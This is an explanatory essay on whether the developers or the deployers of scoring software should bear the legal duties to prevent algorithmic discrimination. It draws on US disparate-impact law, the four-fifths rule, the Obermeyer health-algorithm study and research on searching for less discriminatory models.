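# Developers or deployers: who should bear the legal duties to prevent algorithmic discrimination

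## Developers, deployers and the duties the law can give them

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when software that scores, ranks or filters people unjustifiably disadvantages members of a protected group, such as a race, a sex or people with disabilities. Employers use such software to sort job applicants, banks to decide on loans, landlords to screen tenants and hospitals to prioritise care. Often, another company built the software. The law can then require the company that built it, the organisation that uses it, or both to prevent discrimination. Legislators, courts and scholars disagree about which is right.

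Hiring software shows why it is hard to choose between developers and deployers. A company might train a model that scores applicants' résumés from 0 to 100 and sell it to several hundred employers. Each employer picks its own cut-off, so one interviews everybody above 60 and another only those above 85. At one of these employers, women reach the interview at a much lower rate than men. The company's scores and the employer's cut-off together determine who is interviewed.

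### The roles

The company that builds the tool is the developer, and each employer that uses it is a deployer. EU law calls the developer a "provider", contracts and court rulings often say "vendor", and the EU and Colorado statutes define the boundaries between the roles differently. There may also be an integrator between the two, a company that builds somebody else's model into its own product and sells the result. The résumé company would be an integrator if it had bought a general-purpose language model and built a scoring application on it.

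These labels describe what a company does with a particular system, so two of them can apply to the same company. *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, a paper from the software trade association BSA, gives the example of a bank that makes loan decisions with an AI system. A bank is a deployer if it buys its credit model, and both developer and deployer if it builds the model itself. In the second case, there is no other company to divide the duties with.

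The same paper describes what each company normally knows. Developers know how they designed and trained the system but usually not how customers use it. Integrators know what they changed but have little direct view of the original training or the later use. Deployers know the facts of their own case but seldom know much about the training. BSA represents software vendors and has an interest in limiting their legal duties, but academic critics of the industry describe much the same gaps in knowledge.

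In discussions of who should prevent algorithmic discrimination, the duties of "the engineering team" can mean those of the developer as a company or those of the people in it who train and test the model. A statute that requires the developer to test for bias binds the company, which then tells its engineers to run the tests. Whether those engineers should also have personal legal duties is a separate question.

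### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law recognises two main forms of discrimination. One, disparate treatment, is intentional, as when an employer rejects someone because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. Few employers admit such a motive, so courts let plaintiffs prove it indirectly. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, describes one common sequence under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal statute on employment discrimination. The applicant first shows that they belong to a protected group and were qualified, that the employer turned them down, and that the job stayed open or went to someone outside the group. The employer must then give a legitimate reason for the rejection, and the applicant must prove that this reason is a pretext.

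Software fits this sequence badly because it is unclear whose motive a court should look for. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, raises this problem for constitutional equal-protection claims, which also require intent. The candidates include the many people whose past decisions make up the training data (for the résumé tool, past recruiters), the developers who chose that data and built and tested the system (the vendor's staff), and the users (the employer's hiring managers). Quite possibly, none of them meant to disadvantage anyone.

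Disparate impact needs no intent. It concerns a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group and lacks sufficient justification. The doctrine comes from a Supreme Court case about an employer that introduced aptitude tests for promotion on the very day the 1964 Act took effect, and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. A claim again moves in steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that a particular practice selects one group at a disproportionately lower rate.
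2. The employer must show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative that would have met its needs.

An employer using the résumé tool has to defend a score it did not design. The developer holds much of the evidence that the score predicts good work, and is also the one able to build a "less discriminatory algorithm", a model that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity between groups. But a different cut-off is an alternative the employer can adopt on its own. The defence may also be easier than it looks. The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, whom the Harvard chapter cites, argue that companies will usually have little trouble showing business necessity for AI, because the system is designed to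 optimise for a legitimate business objective.

Title VII covers employers, employment agencies and labour unions, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers creditors. Neither names software suppliers, so in American hiring and lending law the deployer is by default responsible for the outcome, whoever built the model. The Fair Housing Act instead covers activities such as selling, renting, advertising and financing homes. In 2022 the federal government sued Meta under that act, alleging that Meta's algorithms steered housing advertisements to Facebook users by race. Meta both built the algorithms and ran them for advertisers. It agreed to add a second algorithm that rebalances who sees the ads.

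### The four-fifths rule

The usual first measure of disparate impact is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Suppose an employer using the résumé tool gets these results.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 60 | 30% | 1.00 |
| B | 100 | 18 | 18% | 0.60 |

Group B's ratio is 18% divided by 30%, or 0.60, which is below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which a group of federal agencies led by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) issued in 1978. Federal enforcement agencies will generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010, in the EEOC's part; Code of Federal Regulations,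 2013, in the Labor Department's copy). The employer in the table would have needed to select 24 people from group B to reach 0.80.

The four-fifths rule is a screening device, which the EEOC has called a "general rule of thumb". The guidelines do not bind courts, though courts have often deferred to them. An employer can still justify a practice with a selection ratio below 0.80, and can still lose a case when the ratio is higher.

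The ratio can also mislead when groups are very small or very large. If an employer selects 3 of 10 applicants from one group and 2 of 10 from another, the ratio is 0.67, but one more selection from the second group would raise it to 1.00. Selection rates of 30% and 27% give a ratio of 0.90, which looks acceptable, but with 10,000 applicants in each group, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. Statisticians therefore also calculate how likely a gap is to arise by chance. For the figures in the table, the probability is roughly one in forty if both groups really had the same chance of selection.

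The ratio also depends on the cut-off. If the same employer had set a lower cut-off for the same applicants, it might have selected 120 from group A and 51 from group B. Those are rates of 60% and 51%, which give a ratio of 0.85. A model can therefore fail the rule at one cut-off and pass it at another, even though its scores are the same.

The federal government has been backing away from the rule and from disparate impact generally. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded on 9 June that the EEOC's guidance, including the Uniform Guidelines, adopts an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. According to *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, employers could face liability for unequal outcomes whatever their likely intent, which pressured them to discriminate by race. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination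 Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission has also given up disparate-impact cases.

The EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported that final action was projected for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* later reported that the rescission had gone to the White House for review. No report of a final rescission had appeared by early December 2026.

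None of this repeals the statute. Crowell's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), a law firm's client alert, notes that the June opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still face disparate-impact claims under Title VII, although it expects defendants to borrow the department's arguments. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring those claims. The National Law Review observes that, with rescission, employers would mainly lose an officially accepted method for proving that a selection test is job-related. Some states and cities are moving in the opposite direction by requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools.

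### Duty, liability and accountability

A compliance duty is something the law requires in advance, such as testing, documenting or notifying, whether or not anyone has come to harm. Liability means having to answer in court for a harm that has occurred, usually by paying money. The two can fall on different companies. A legislature could order the developer of the résumé tool to test it for disparities before sale, but leave rejected applicants to sue the employer. An employer can also lose a lawsuit after running every test the law asks for. An indemnity clause in a contract can oblige one company to pay for the other's legal losses.

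Title VII works mostly through liability, though it also imposes some record-keeping duties. Newer proposals lean towards preventive duties. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* surveys 75 federal and state bills, some enacted and some only proposed, and finds four methods: prohibiting certain uses, regulating the process, regulating the inputs and regulating the outputs. More than 80% of the bills regulate outputs, for instance by requiring companies to test, audit, report on or adjust a system according to its results. Such a rule still leaves open who must run the test. The developer can test the system on sample data before selling it, and the employer can test it on real applicants afterwards.

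Writers often use the word "accountability" loosely. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) distinguishes two senses. The first is a virtue, the quality of being open and responsive. The second is an arrangement in which someone must explain their conduct to a forum, such as a regulator, which weighs the explanation and may impose consequences. The second sense is the useful one here. A developer that must show a regulator its test results is accountable in this sense even if no applicant could sue it.

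### The problem of many hands

Assigning any of these responsibilities runs into what philosophers and political theorists call the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. As Cobbe and colleagues summarise her argument, groups and organisations produce computer systems, often with components that others wrote, so there may be no individual who can account for the whole. Nissenbaum also noticed that software vendors at the time claimed strong property rights in their products, while their licences disclaimed responsibility for what the products did.

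Cobbe and colleagues argue that the problem has since spread from within organisations to the links between them. Many applications now rely on services that other companies host and control. One application may use several, and typically no single company controls the whole chain. Cobbe and colleagues mention exam-monitoring software, sold to universities, that repackaged Amazon's facial recognition. If a service works poorly for some groups, so will every application built on it, and the customers may not be able to tell where the fault began.

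Each company can also see only a step or two along the supply chain, a limit Cobbe and colleagues call the accountability horizon. Upstream companies do not know all the uses to which customers will put their systems, and downstream companies cannot inspect the models. In many cases, they conclude, nobody knows enough about both production and use to assess the risks reliably. That counts against giving all the duties to one company. But the paper is a conceptual analysis, with no measurements of how often the horizon prevents reliable assessment. It also mainly concerns general-purpose services with countless uses, whereas the developer of a résumé-scoring tool at least knows that its customers are hiring.

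### Three positions and one argument

The developer-first position is that the company that built the system should bear the main compliance duties. The employer would keep lesser duties, such as using the tool as intended and reporting problems.

The deployer-first position is that the organisation using a system to make decisions about people should bear the main compliance duties, because it chose the purpose, the applicants and the cut-off. The developer would owe that organisation little more than accurate documentation.

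Under the shared position, each company has the duties that match what it knows and controls. BSA defends a version in which the deployer is generally best placed to check that the system is used as intended, arrange human oversight, review outputs and receive complaints. These duties would require considerable work from the customers of BSA's members.

Developer-first is the most definite of the three, and its case can be written as an argument:

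1. The developer has, or can most easily get, the information needed to foresee whether the system will discriminate.
2. The developer controls the choices that largely determine whether it does.
3. What only the deployer knows or decides, such as who applies and where the cut-off lies, does not usually change the outcome enough to undo premises 1 and 2.
4. The developer can therefore prevent discrimination at a lower total cost than its deployers can.
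5. Compliance duties should go to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply.
6. So the main compliance duties should go to the developer.

The first four premises are factual and may be true of some kinds of system but not others. The fifth is a principle about how to distribute burdens. Someone could accept that the developer can prevent discrimination at the lowest cost and still hold that an employer who profits from a hiring decision ought to bear the duty for it. The conclusion covers only compliance duties and is consistent with leaving liability where Title VII already puts it.

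Placing the duties on developers is appealing in large part because one company can test and repair a model once, while several hundred employers would each have to repeat the work. How much work this saves depends on how well a test on the developer's data predicts what will happen among each employer's applicants.

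## Do developers have the information needed to prevent discrimination?

The developer-first argument starts from the claim that the developer has, or can most easily get, the information needed to foresee whether a system will discriminate. Part of this is clearly true of the résumé tool, because its developer chose the training data and the outcome to predict before any employer bought it. But knowing these facts may not be enough to foresee a disparity at a particular employer, because that also depends on who applies and how the employer uses the scores.

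### What only the developer normally knows

A developer normally knows several things about a model that its customers do not:

- Where the training data came from. For the résumé tool, this means whose résumés they were, which employers and years they came from, and which groups were scarce among them.
- Which outcome the model learned to predict, known as the label. No database records who is a "good applicant", so the developer has to pick something that a database does record, such as whether past recruiters interviewed a person or how a supervisor later rated them.
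- Which features it tried and dropped. A developer might have removed gaps in employment from the inputs because they added little accuracy, or because they lowered women's scores.
- Error rates by group before release, if it measured them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that developers of general-purpose models know what data they used, what safety problems arose during development and how the models performed in internal tests, but usually limit what they disclose about the data. Employers that buy hiring software often receive high-level summaries instead of detailed documentation, although they bear the legal liability, according to *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026).

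Even good documentation can omit the detail that matters. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026), a study of court disputes over automated systems, describes an audit of the source code of FST, a DNA-analysis program. The audit found that FST ignored certain weakly informative locations in the genome, which later proved to overstate the likelihood of guilt. Nobody could have learned this from the description of the program's method. The auditors saw the code only because a court had ordered its release, and courts refused such orders in 21 of 24 proceedings over a similar program, TrueAllele. These disputes were about the reliability of evidence, not discrimination, but a feature that the résumé developer dropped would be just as hard to discover from outside.

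Customers can learn some things about a model without the developer's help. Cen and colleagues argue that one form of access can often replace another, so someone who cannot inspect a model may learn about as much by sending it many queries and studying the logs. An employer could submit pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's first name and compare the scores. This would show whether names affect the score, but anyone repairing the model would also need to know why, which the test would not explain.

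### The health-care algorithm that predicted cost

The best-documented case for thinking that developers have the information they need to prevent discrimination comes from health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (October 2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that health systems and insurers used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million people in the United States each year. The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, outputs and objective, along with data on the patients' later health, a combination that outsiders rarely get.

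Their data covered 2013 to 2015 at one large academic hospital. The main sample contained 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. The algorithm turned each patient's insurance claims from the previous year into a risk score. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The researchers compared the scores with the patients' actual health, measured by the number of active chronic conditions and by laboratory results such as blood sugar.

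Among patients with scores at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients automatically identified for the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%.

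The disparity came from the label, which is the outcome an algorithm is trained to predict. The manufacturer had used future medical costs as a stand-in for medical need. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to have costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' costs were $1,801 a year lower on average because they received less care. The algorithm's scores therefore understated how sick Black patients were relative to white patients.

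Autor's lecture slides for MIT economics students, *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions* (2025), present the case as a puzzle. Race was not an input, patients with identical medical histories got identical scores, and the scores were calibrated, meaning a given score corresponded to the same average cost in both groups. A developer that tested the model only against cost, the label it was trained to predict, would have found nothing wrong.

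The researchers next trained three models of their own on the hospital's data, changing only the label. They compared the patients each model placed in the top 3% of risk.

| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
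| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models were reasonably good at finding both expensive patients and sick ones, and a developer could have defended choosing any of them. Yet the share of Black patients in the top group was nearly twice as high with the last label as with the first.

Obermeyer and colleagues then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. It found the same pattern, with Black patients having 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients at equal scores. Together they tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and left the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. They tested the change on existing data, and the article mentions putting an improved version into use only as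 a goal.

The case supports the premise, with a qualification. It was publicly known that the algorithm predicted cost, and an actuaries' society had compared the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they did so. But nobody had compared the scores with patients' health by race, and the hospital had the records needed for that comparison. The manufacturer did not have the crucial finding until outsiders brought it. Once it looked, though, it could check the finding on roughly 75 times as many patients as the researchers had, and it could test a repair.

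The people closest to the patients did not make up for the error either. Of the patients the hospital enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, proved that extra information can make a model worse when its label is only a proxy for the true outcome. Suppose a model predicts arrests as a proxy for crime, and two people have the same arrest record, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer offences, since each offence was more likely to lead to an arrest. But a model that includes neighbourhood will rate the person as riskier, because another arrest is more likely. A developer should leave out a feature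 if, with the other features held fixed, it is positively correlated with the proxy and negatively correlated with the true outcome, or the reverse.

Developers can seldom check this condition because they rarely have data on the true outcome. The résumé tool is an example. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that hiring algorithms learn from employment decisions or supervisors' ratings, which reflect race and gender biases. Nobody can observe how well the rejected applicants would have done the job. The developer knows which proxy it chose but may be unable to measure how far that proxy differs from actual job performance.

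### What developers cannot see

Calculating an impact ratio requires knowing which group each applicant belongs to. Developers of hiring software often lack this information because the employer may never have asked for it, applicants may have declined to give it, or it may be in a different system. Job platforms such as LinkedIn and Indeed also hold applicant data that an audit would need, and Sharma and Molamohammadi note that the platforms have no obligation to share it. Who holds which data has also become an issue in the litigation over Workday's hiring software.

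New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023, requires employers to obtain annual bias audits of automated hiring tools. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that auditors are not allowed to infer an applicant's race or sex from other information, so applicants who did not report it are left out of the calculation. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite an analysis of 116 audits that found widespread under-reporting, with missing demographic data among the causes.

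Missing answers can hide a disparity. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the employer selects 30 men and 20 women. The impact ratio is 20% divided by 30%, or 0.67. If 30 of the rejected women had left the question about sex blank, the auditor would count 20 women selected out of 70, a rate of 29%, and the ratio would rise to 0.95. Real gaps in the data may be less lopsided, but an auditor who sees only the completed answers cannot tell whether they are.

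Developers also tend not to see the final decision. The résumé tool produces a score, then a recruiter reads the application, a manager interviews the candidate and someone is hired. A developer whose software runs on employers' own computers may see none of this. One that hosts the tool as an online service can see more, because the résumés and scores pass through its systems. Cobbe and colleagues observe that large providers already use customers' data and applications to test and refine their models. Providers could use the same access to test for disparities in the scores, but they would still need the employer's records to see who was hired.

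Each company can see only so far along a supply chain, and this limit, called the accountability horizon, adds to these gaps. If the résumé company is an integrator that built its tool on a general-purpose language model, the model's original developer may not know that anyone is using it to score applicants. Cobbe and colleagues also note that the people who decide what a model should predict, and from which inputs, are far from its use, while those closest to its use generally cannot influence the design. A hospital may understand that cost is a poor measure of need but have no say in whether the model predicts cost.

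Developers do not always understand the risks of the systems they build. Under the previous administration, the Justice Department and other federal agencies warned in their *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) that how many automated systems work is unclear, sometimes even to their developers.

### Why knowledge of risk fails to reach the deployer

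A paper from July 2026 by Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, gives three reasons why the organisation using an AI system may be unaware of risks that arose earlier in the supply chain:

1. A company upstream knows about the risk but keeps it to itself, most likely for reasons of commercial confidentiality.
2. The company that created the risk does not know that it did so.
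3. The risk comes from the interaction of several companies' technologies, and appears only when the system is in use.

A hiring-software vendor might treat its test results as a trade secret. The manufacturer of the health-care algorithm seems to have been unaware of the bias before the researchers called. Sharma and Molamohammadi describe a résumé parser, the component that extracts facts from a document, that shows no bias by itself but contributes to discrimination when someone combines it with a certain ranking algorithm and cut-off. They also argue that no single company could audit such a system, even if all the companies involved cooperated. They base this conclusion on a review of literature and regulations, not on an attempted audit.

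Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, write mainly about autonomous systems that act without human approval, which are harder to predict than a model that scores résumés. They would keep the user primarily responsible but have regulators pay more attention to what upstream companies contributed to the risk. Yet only the last of their reasons describes something a developer could not have discovered by examining its own product.

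The same gap appears after a decision has gone wrong. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, published on 25 November 2026 by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Jankov and Piernot argue that EU law is getting better at establishing which organisation had the legal duty. But that organisation, they say, often lacks the technical evidence to explain the decision. Companies commonly log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but often not the model version, configuration or thresholds that shaped the result. Suppliers also update hosted models, so a system tested in spring may behave differently in autumn.

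If a rejected applicant complains in November about a score from June, it may be impossible to tell which version of the tool produced the score. The developer may have had this information in June but lost it since. The analysis includes no figures on how often this happens, but a comparatively simple remedy is for the developer to keep a record of versions and the employer to keep a record of its settings.

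### Has, could obtain, or nobody has yet

The premise is easier to judge after separating information by how the developer could come by it.

| Information | Examples for the résumé tool | What it takes to use it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer already has it | The label, the source of the training data, the features it dropped | Disclosure |
| The developer could obtain it at reasonable cost | Scores for men and women on a sample of résumés, selection rates that customers agree to share | Testing and cooperation |
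| Nobody has it until the system is in use | Who applies to a new customer, how its recruiters respond to the scores | Monitoring |

The claim that developers have the information needed to prevent discrimination is strongest for information they already hold and weakest for information nobody has yet. Developers have no natural advantage in getting the latter and may be the last to learn it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about information that others have but developers don't, and the cost of obtaining it varies a good deal.

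The easiest questions for developers to answer require no data. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) has developers ask at the design stage whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs. It also describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. These mostly indicate that someone uses health care often, so the model may work less well for people who rarely see a doctor. A developer could notice this by reading the model's list of features.

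Statistical tests can also require fairly little data, provided the right records exist. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, published in 2025, returned to the health-care case with a method for comparing candidate labels. The method needed 1,024 patient records, about 3% of those available, with equal numbers of Black and white patients, to identify the label that minimised bias. However, the researchers already knew which label that was. Their data also included each patient's race and a better measure of health, whereas a developer of résumé-screening software may have neither kind of information.

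Data can also be very hard to obtain. Obermeyer (2025), in *Testimony Before the Committee on Oversight & Government Reform*, told Congress that assembling the data for a study of sudden cardiac death took ten years, and that he ultimately worked with collaborators in Sweden because it was easier there. He also said that evaluating a model on representative data it has not seen before can catch racial bias, but that many AI devices authorised by the US medical regulator come with limited information about such evaluation. He proposes, among other things, shared testing by independent bodies. Obermeyer co-founded a company that supplies data for such tests, so he has a commercial interest in the idea, but independent testers could be a source of information besides the developer and the deployer.

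A developer that can collect results from its customers can measure selection rates more precisely than any one of them. Suppose an employer receives 50 applications from a small ethnic group and selects 20% of them. The standard error of that rate, a measure of how far chance alone typically moves it, is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 50), or about 5.7 percentage points, which could easily hide a real disparity. If 300 employers each have 50 such applicants, the developer can pool all 15,000, and the standard error falls to about 0.3 points. But the pooled rate is an average, so it could look acceptable even if a few employers have serious disparities.

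### Whether a duty can create the knowledge

The law often requires people to find things out, and a duty to test would require developers to look for discrimination they do not know about. This would address the concern that it may seem unfair to make them responsible for preventing it. The manufacturer of the health-care algorithm replicated the researchers' analysis once they contacted it. A legal duty to compare the algorithm's scores with patients' health, by race, might have prompted the same work before the product reached any hospital.

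Without a duty to test, a developer may even have a reason not to, because results that reveal a disparity are potential evidence against the company. In the cases that Cen and colleagues studied, settlements often followed when courts forced companies to disclose material that revealed clear flaws. A developer that never ran the test has no such results to disclose. If every developer must test, none can avoid producing this evidence, and those that would have tested voluntarily are no longer at a disadvantage.

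New York's experience suggests that requiring tests is not enough by itself. Local Law 144 imposes duties on employers but not on vendors, who can decline to take part in an audit by citing trade secrets. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite research in which only 5% of employers had posted the required reports. The quality of the audits is also doubtful. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) reports that the law sets no requirements for the data, and that the population breakdowns in some published audits suggest the data may not have come from New York City. The law also lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. The paper recommends dropping that rule and using only data from the past 12 months of hiring relevant to the city.

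Other duties could give developers more information about how their models are used. Cobbe and colleagues mention "know your customer" checks, which banks already perform, as a way for AI providers to learn what their customers intend to do. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) proposes that providers disclose which deployers use their models and in which fields. Otherwise, it argues, each side can blame the other while the harm continues. If the developer of a general-purpose model knew it was being used to score job applicants, the developer could at least test it for that purpose and record the results in a model card. The developer still could not know in advance how a particular employer's recruiters would use the scores. A law can only address that by requiring someone to monitor the outcomes and report them.

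A statute can require employers as well as developers to gather information they lack, which also weakens the argument that developers should bear the duties because they have the information. What developers know today matters less than who could obtain the missing information with the least effort. Developers can clearly obtain the label and the training data more easily, while employers can usually obtain applicants' race and sex and the final selections more easily. A duty on developers to test with real applicants would therefore need a matching duty on employers to supply the data.

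## Do developers control whether the system discriminates?

A developer might know exactly how its model will affect each group and still be unable to do much about it. The developer-first argument therefore also requires that the developer control the choices that largely determine whether a system discriminates. Much of the support for this premise comes from research on how many different models a developer could build for the same task.

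### Why equally accurate models can have different disparities

In practice, many models can predict about equally well while making mistakes about different people, so reducing a disparity need not reduce accuracy. Computer scientists call this model multiplicity. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a group of ten people. If the best achievable model misclassifies one of them, there can be ten models with 90% accuracy, each wrong about a different person. With 20 people and four mistakes, there are 4,845 ways to distribute them.

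Some of these ways are better for one group than for others. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, 50 of each would do it well, and a developer has two models for choosing among them.

| Model | Group | Suitable applicants selected | Unsuitable applicants selected | Mistakes | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Men | 45 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 20 | 60% |
| A | Women | 30 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 20 | 30% |
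| B | Men | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 20 | 50% |
| B | Women | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 20 | 50% |

Both models are right about 160 of the 200 applicants (80%), but model A's impact ratio is 0.50 and model B's is 1.00. A developer that measured only accuracy would have no reason to prefer B, and might never build it.

Training can produce different models because it involves many choices with no single right answer, such as which features to include, which records to train on and how many times to pass through them. Black and colleagues compare the process to a tree in which each choice follows one branch and leaves the others unexplored. To find a less discriminatory algorithm, the developer has to go back, try other branches and compare the resulting models on disparities as well as accuracy.

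There is a limit to what this can achieve. Suppose instead that 60 of the men and 40 of the women were suitable. A perfect model would select 60% of men and 40% of women. Equalising those rates would require at least 20 wrong decisions out of 200, so no model with equal rates could be more than 90% accurate. But if the developer's current model is 80% accurate, an equally accurate model with no disparity must exist, at least mathematically. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas prove a general version of this result in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024). They find that the limit rarely matters except at unrealistically high accuracy, but caution that a developer may be unable to learn an equally accurate, less discriminatory model from its data.

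### The proposed duty to search

Black and colleagues argue that the law should require companies to search for less discriminatory algorithms before using a model in employment, housing or credit. In a disparate-impact case, the plaintiff usually has to show that a less discriminatory alternative exists. Under their proposal, a defendant would have to show that it had made a reasonable search before it could establish business necessity. Regulators could also require searches directly. The company would need collected or inferred demographic data, a procedure for testing and searching, and a record of why it stopped searching.

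Their main practical argument is that developers already compare candidate models to find the most accurate one, so they can also compare them for disparity. Rejected applicants generally have neither the data nor the computing resources to do this. How much searching is reasonable would depend on its cost, what others in the industry do and how severe the disparity is.

Their evidence includes a study by Coston and colleagues, who searched among models within 1% of a baseline's accuracy and found some with racial disparities in selection more than 10% lower. That study examined a tool for assessing criminal risk, a field the proposal leaves out.

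After civil rights groups raised concerns, the lending company Upstart agreed in December 2020 to let an independent monitor examine its model, which approved Black applicants at a significantly lower rate than white applicants. The monitor trained alternatives on different subsets of the model's features and adjusted the settings that govern training. To decide which alternatives performed well enough, it estimated how much the original model's performance score could vary by chance. The 68% range was 10 points either side of the average, and the 95% range was 20 points.

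One alternative within the narrower range significantly reduced the disparities in approval for Black and Hispanic applicants. Another reduced them further but fell only within the wider range. Upstart said the monitor's approach would compromise accuracy unacceptably and declined to adopt it. The search had also taken almost two years, during which Upstart had replaced the original model. Two of the article's authors advised the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a party to the agreement, during the monitoring.

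The case shows that the company that owns a model can refuse to adopt a less discriminatory one even after someone else has found it. It also shows that the result depends heavily on how the company defines "equally accurate". Black and colleagues want to require companies to justify that definition, because a company that accepts no loss of accuracy will almost never find an alternative it has to adopt.

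The article mostly treats the company that builds a model and the company that uses it as the same company. This makes little difference for a bank that builds its own credit model. But an employer that buys the résumé tool cannot retrain it, so it could carry out a duty to search only by asking the developer to search or by choosing another product.

### Whether the gains hold on new data

A model can have a small disparity on the data a developer used to choose it and a larger one among real applicants. Picking the least disparate of many models makes this more likely, because its small disparity may be partly due to chance. Laufer and colleagues tested how serious the problem is on two public datasets, Adult, which is used to predict whether someone earns over $50,000 a year, and German Credit, which is used to predict creditworthiness. They drew up to 100 models at random from a pool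 of 10,000, picked the one with the smallest disparity on one part of the data, and measured its disparity on another part not used to choose it.

On Adult, the disparity fell for every type of model. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, retraining on resampled data reduced the gap in selection rates by about one percentage point compared with the average candidate, and slightly improved performance. The gap fell by 4.5 points with single decision trees. With logistic regression, a simpler statistical model, it fell by 1.7 points, but performance also declined. On German Credit, a much smaller dataset with very little disparity to begin with, there was no statistically significant reduction.

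The searches often missed the best candidate. With random forests on the Adult dataset, the chosen model was the least disparate of the 100 on new data only 37% of the time. Laufer and colleagues conclude that it may be unwise to punish a company for rejecting a model that later proves less discriminatory, since even a good-faith search will reject such models.

Critics of a duty to search have also asked when a company could stop, since there might always be a better model to find. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) offers a stopping rule. The developer sets the cost of training one more model, *c*, and the value of reducing the disparity by one unit, *b*. It can stop when the expected reduction from one more model is no greater than *c*/*b*.

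The developer cannot know this expected reduction, but it can calculate an upper limit by multiplying the smallest disparity found so far by the highest plausible chance that the next model will have a smaller one. With 95% confidence, that chance is at most about 11% after 61 models and about 1% after 1,001. If the smallest disparity so far is 8 percentage points, the expected reduction from one more model is at most 0.9 points after 61 models and 0.08 points after 1,001. A company could show this calculation to a court. The calculation covers only repeated use of the same training procedure, so it would not show whether different features or a different label would have reduced the disparity more.

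Hays and colleagues tried the rule on public datasets about income, employment and mortgages. The most and least disparate models were often about 20% apart in disparity but almost always less than 5% apart in accuracy. After about 60 models, each further one reduced the disparity by only hundredths of a percent. Training a model cost around $0.00004. But they trained the models on samples of 3,000 records. Lenders may have millions, and Hays and colleagues expect models trained on more data to vary less. Neither their results nor those of Laufer and colleagues show how much a search would achieve for commercial hiring software.

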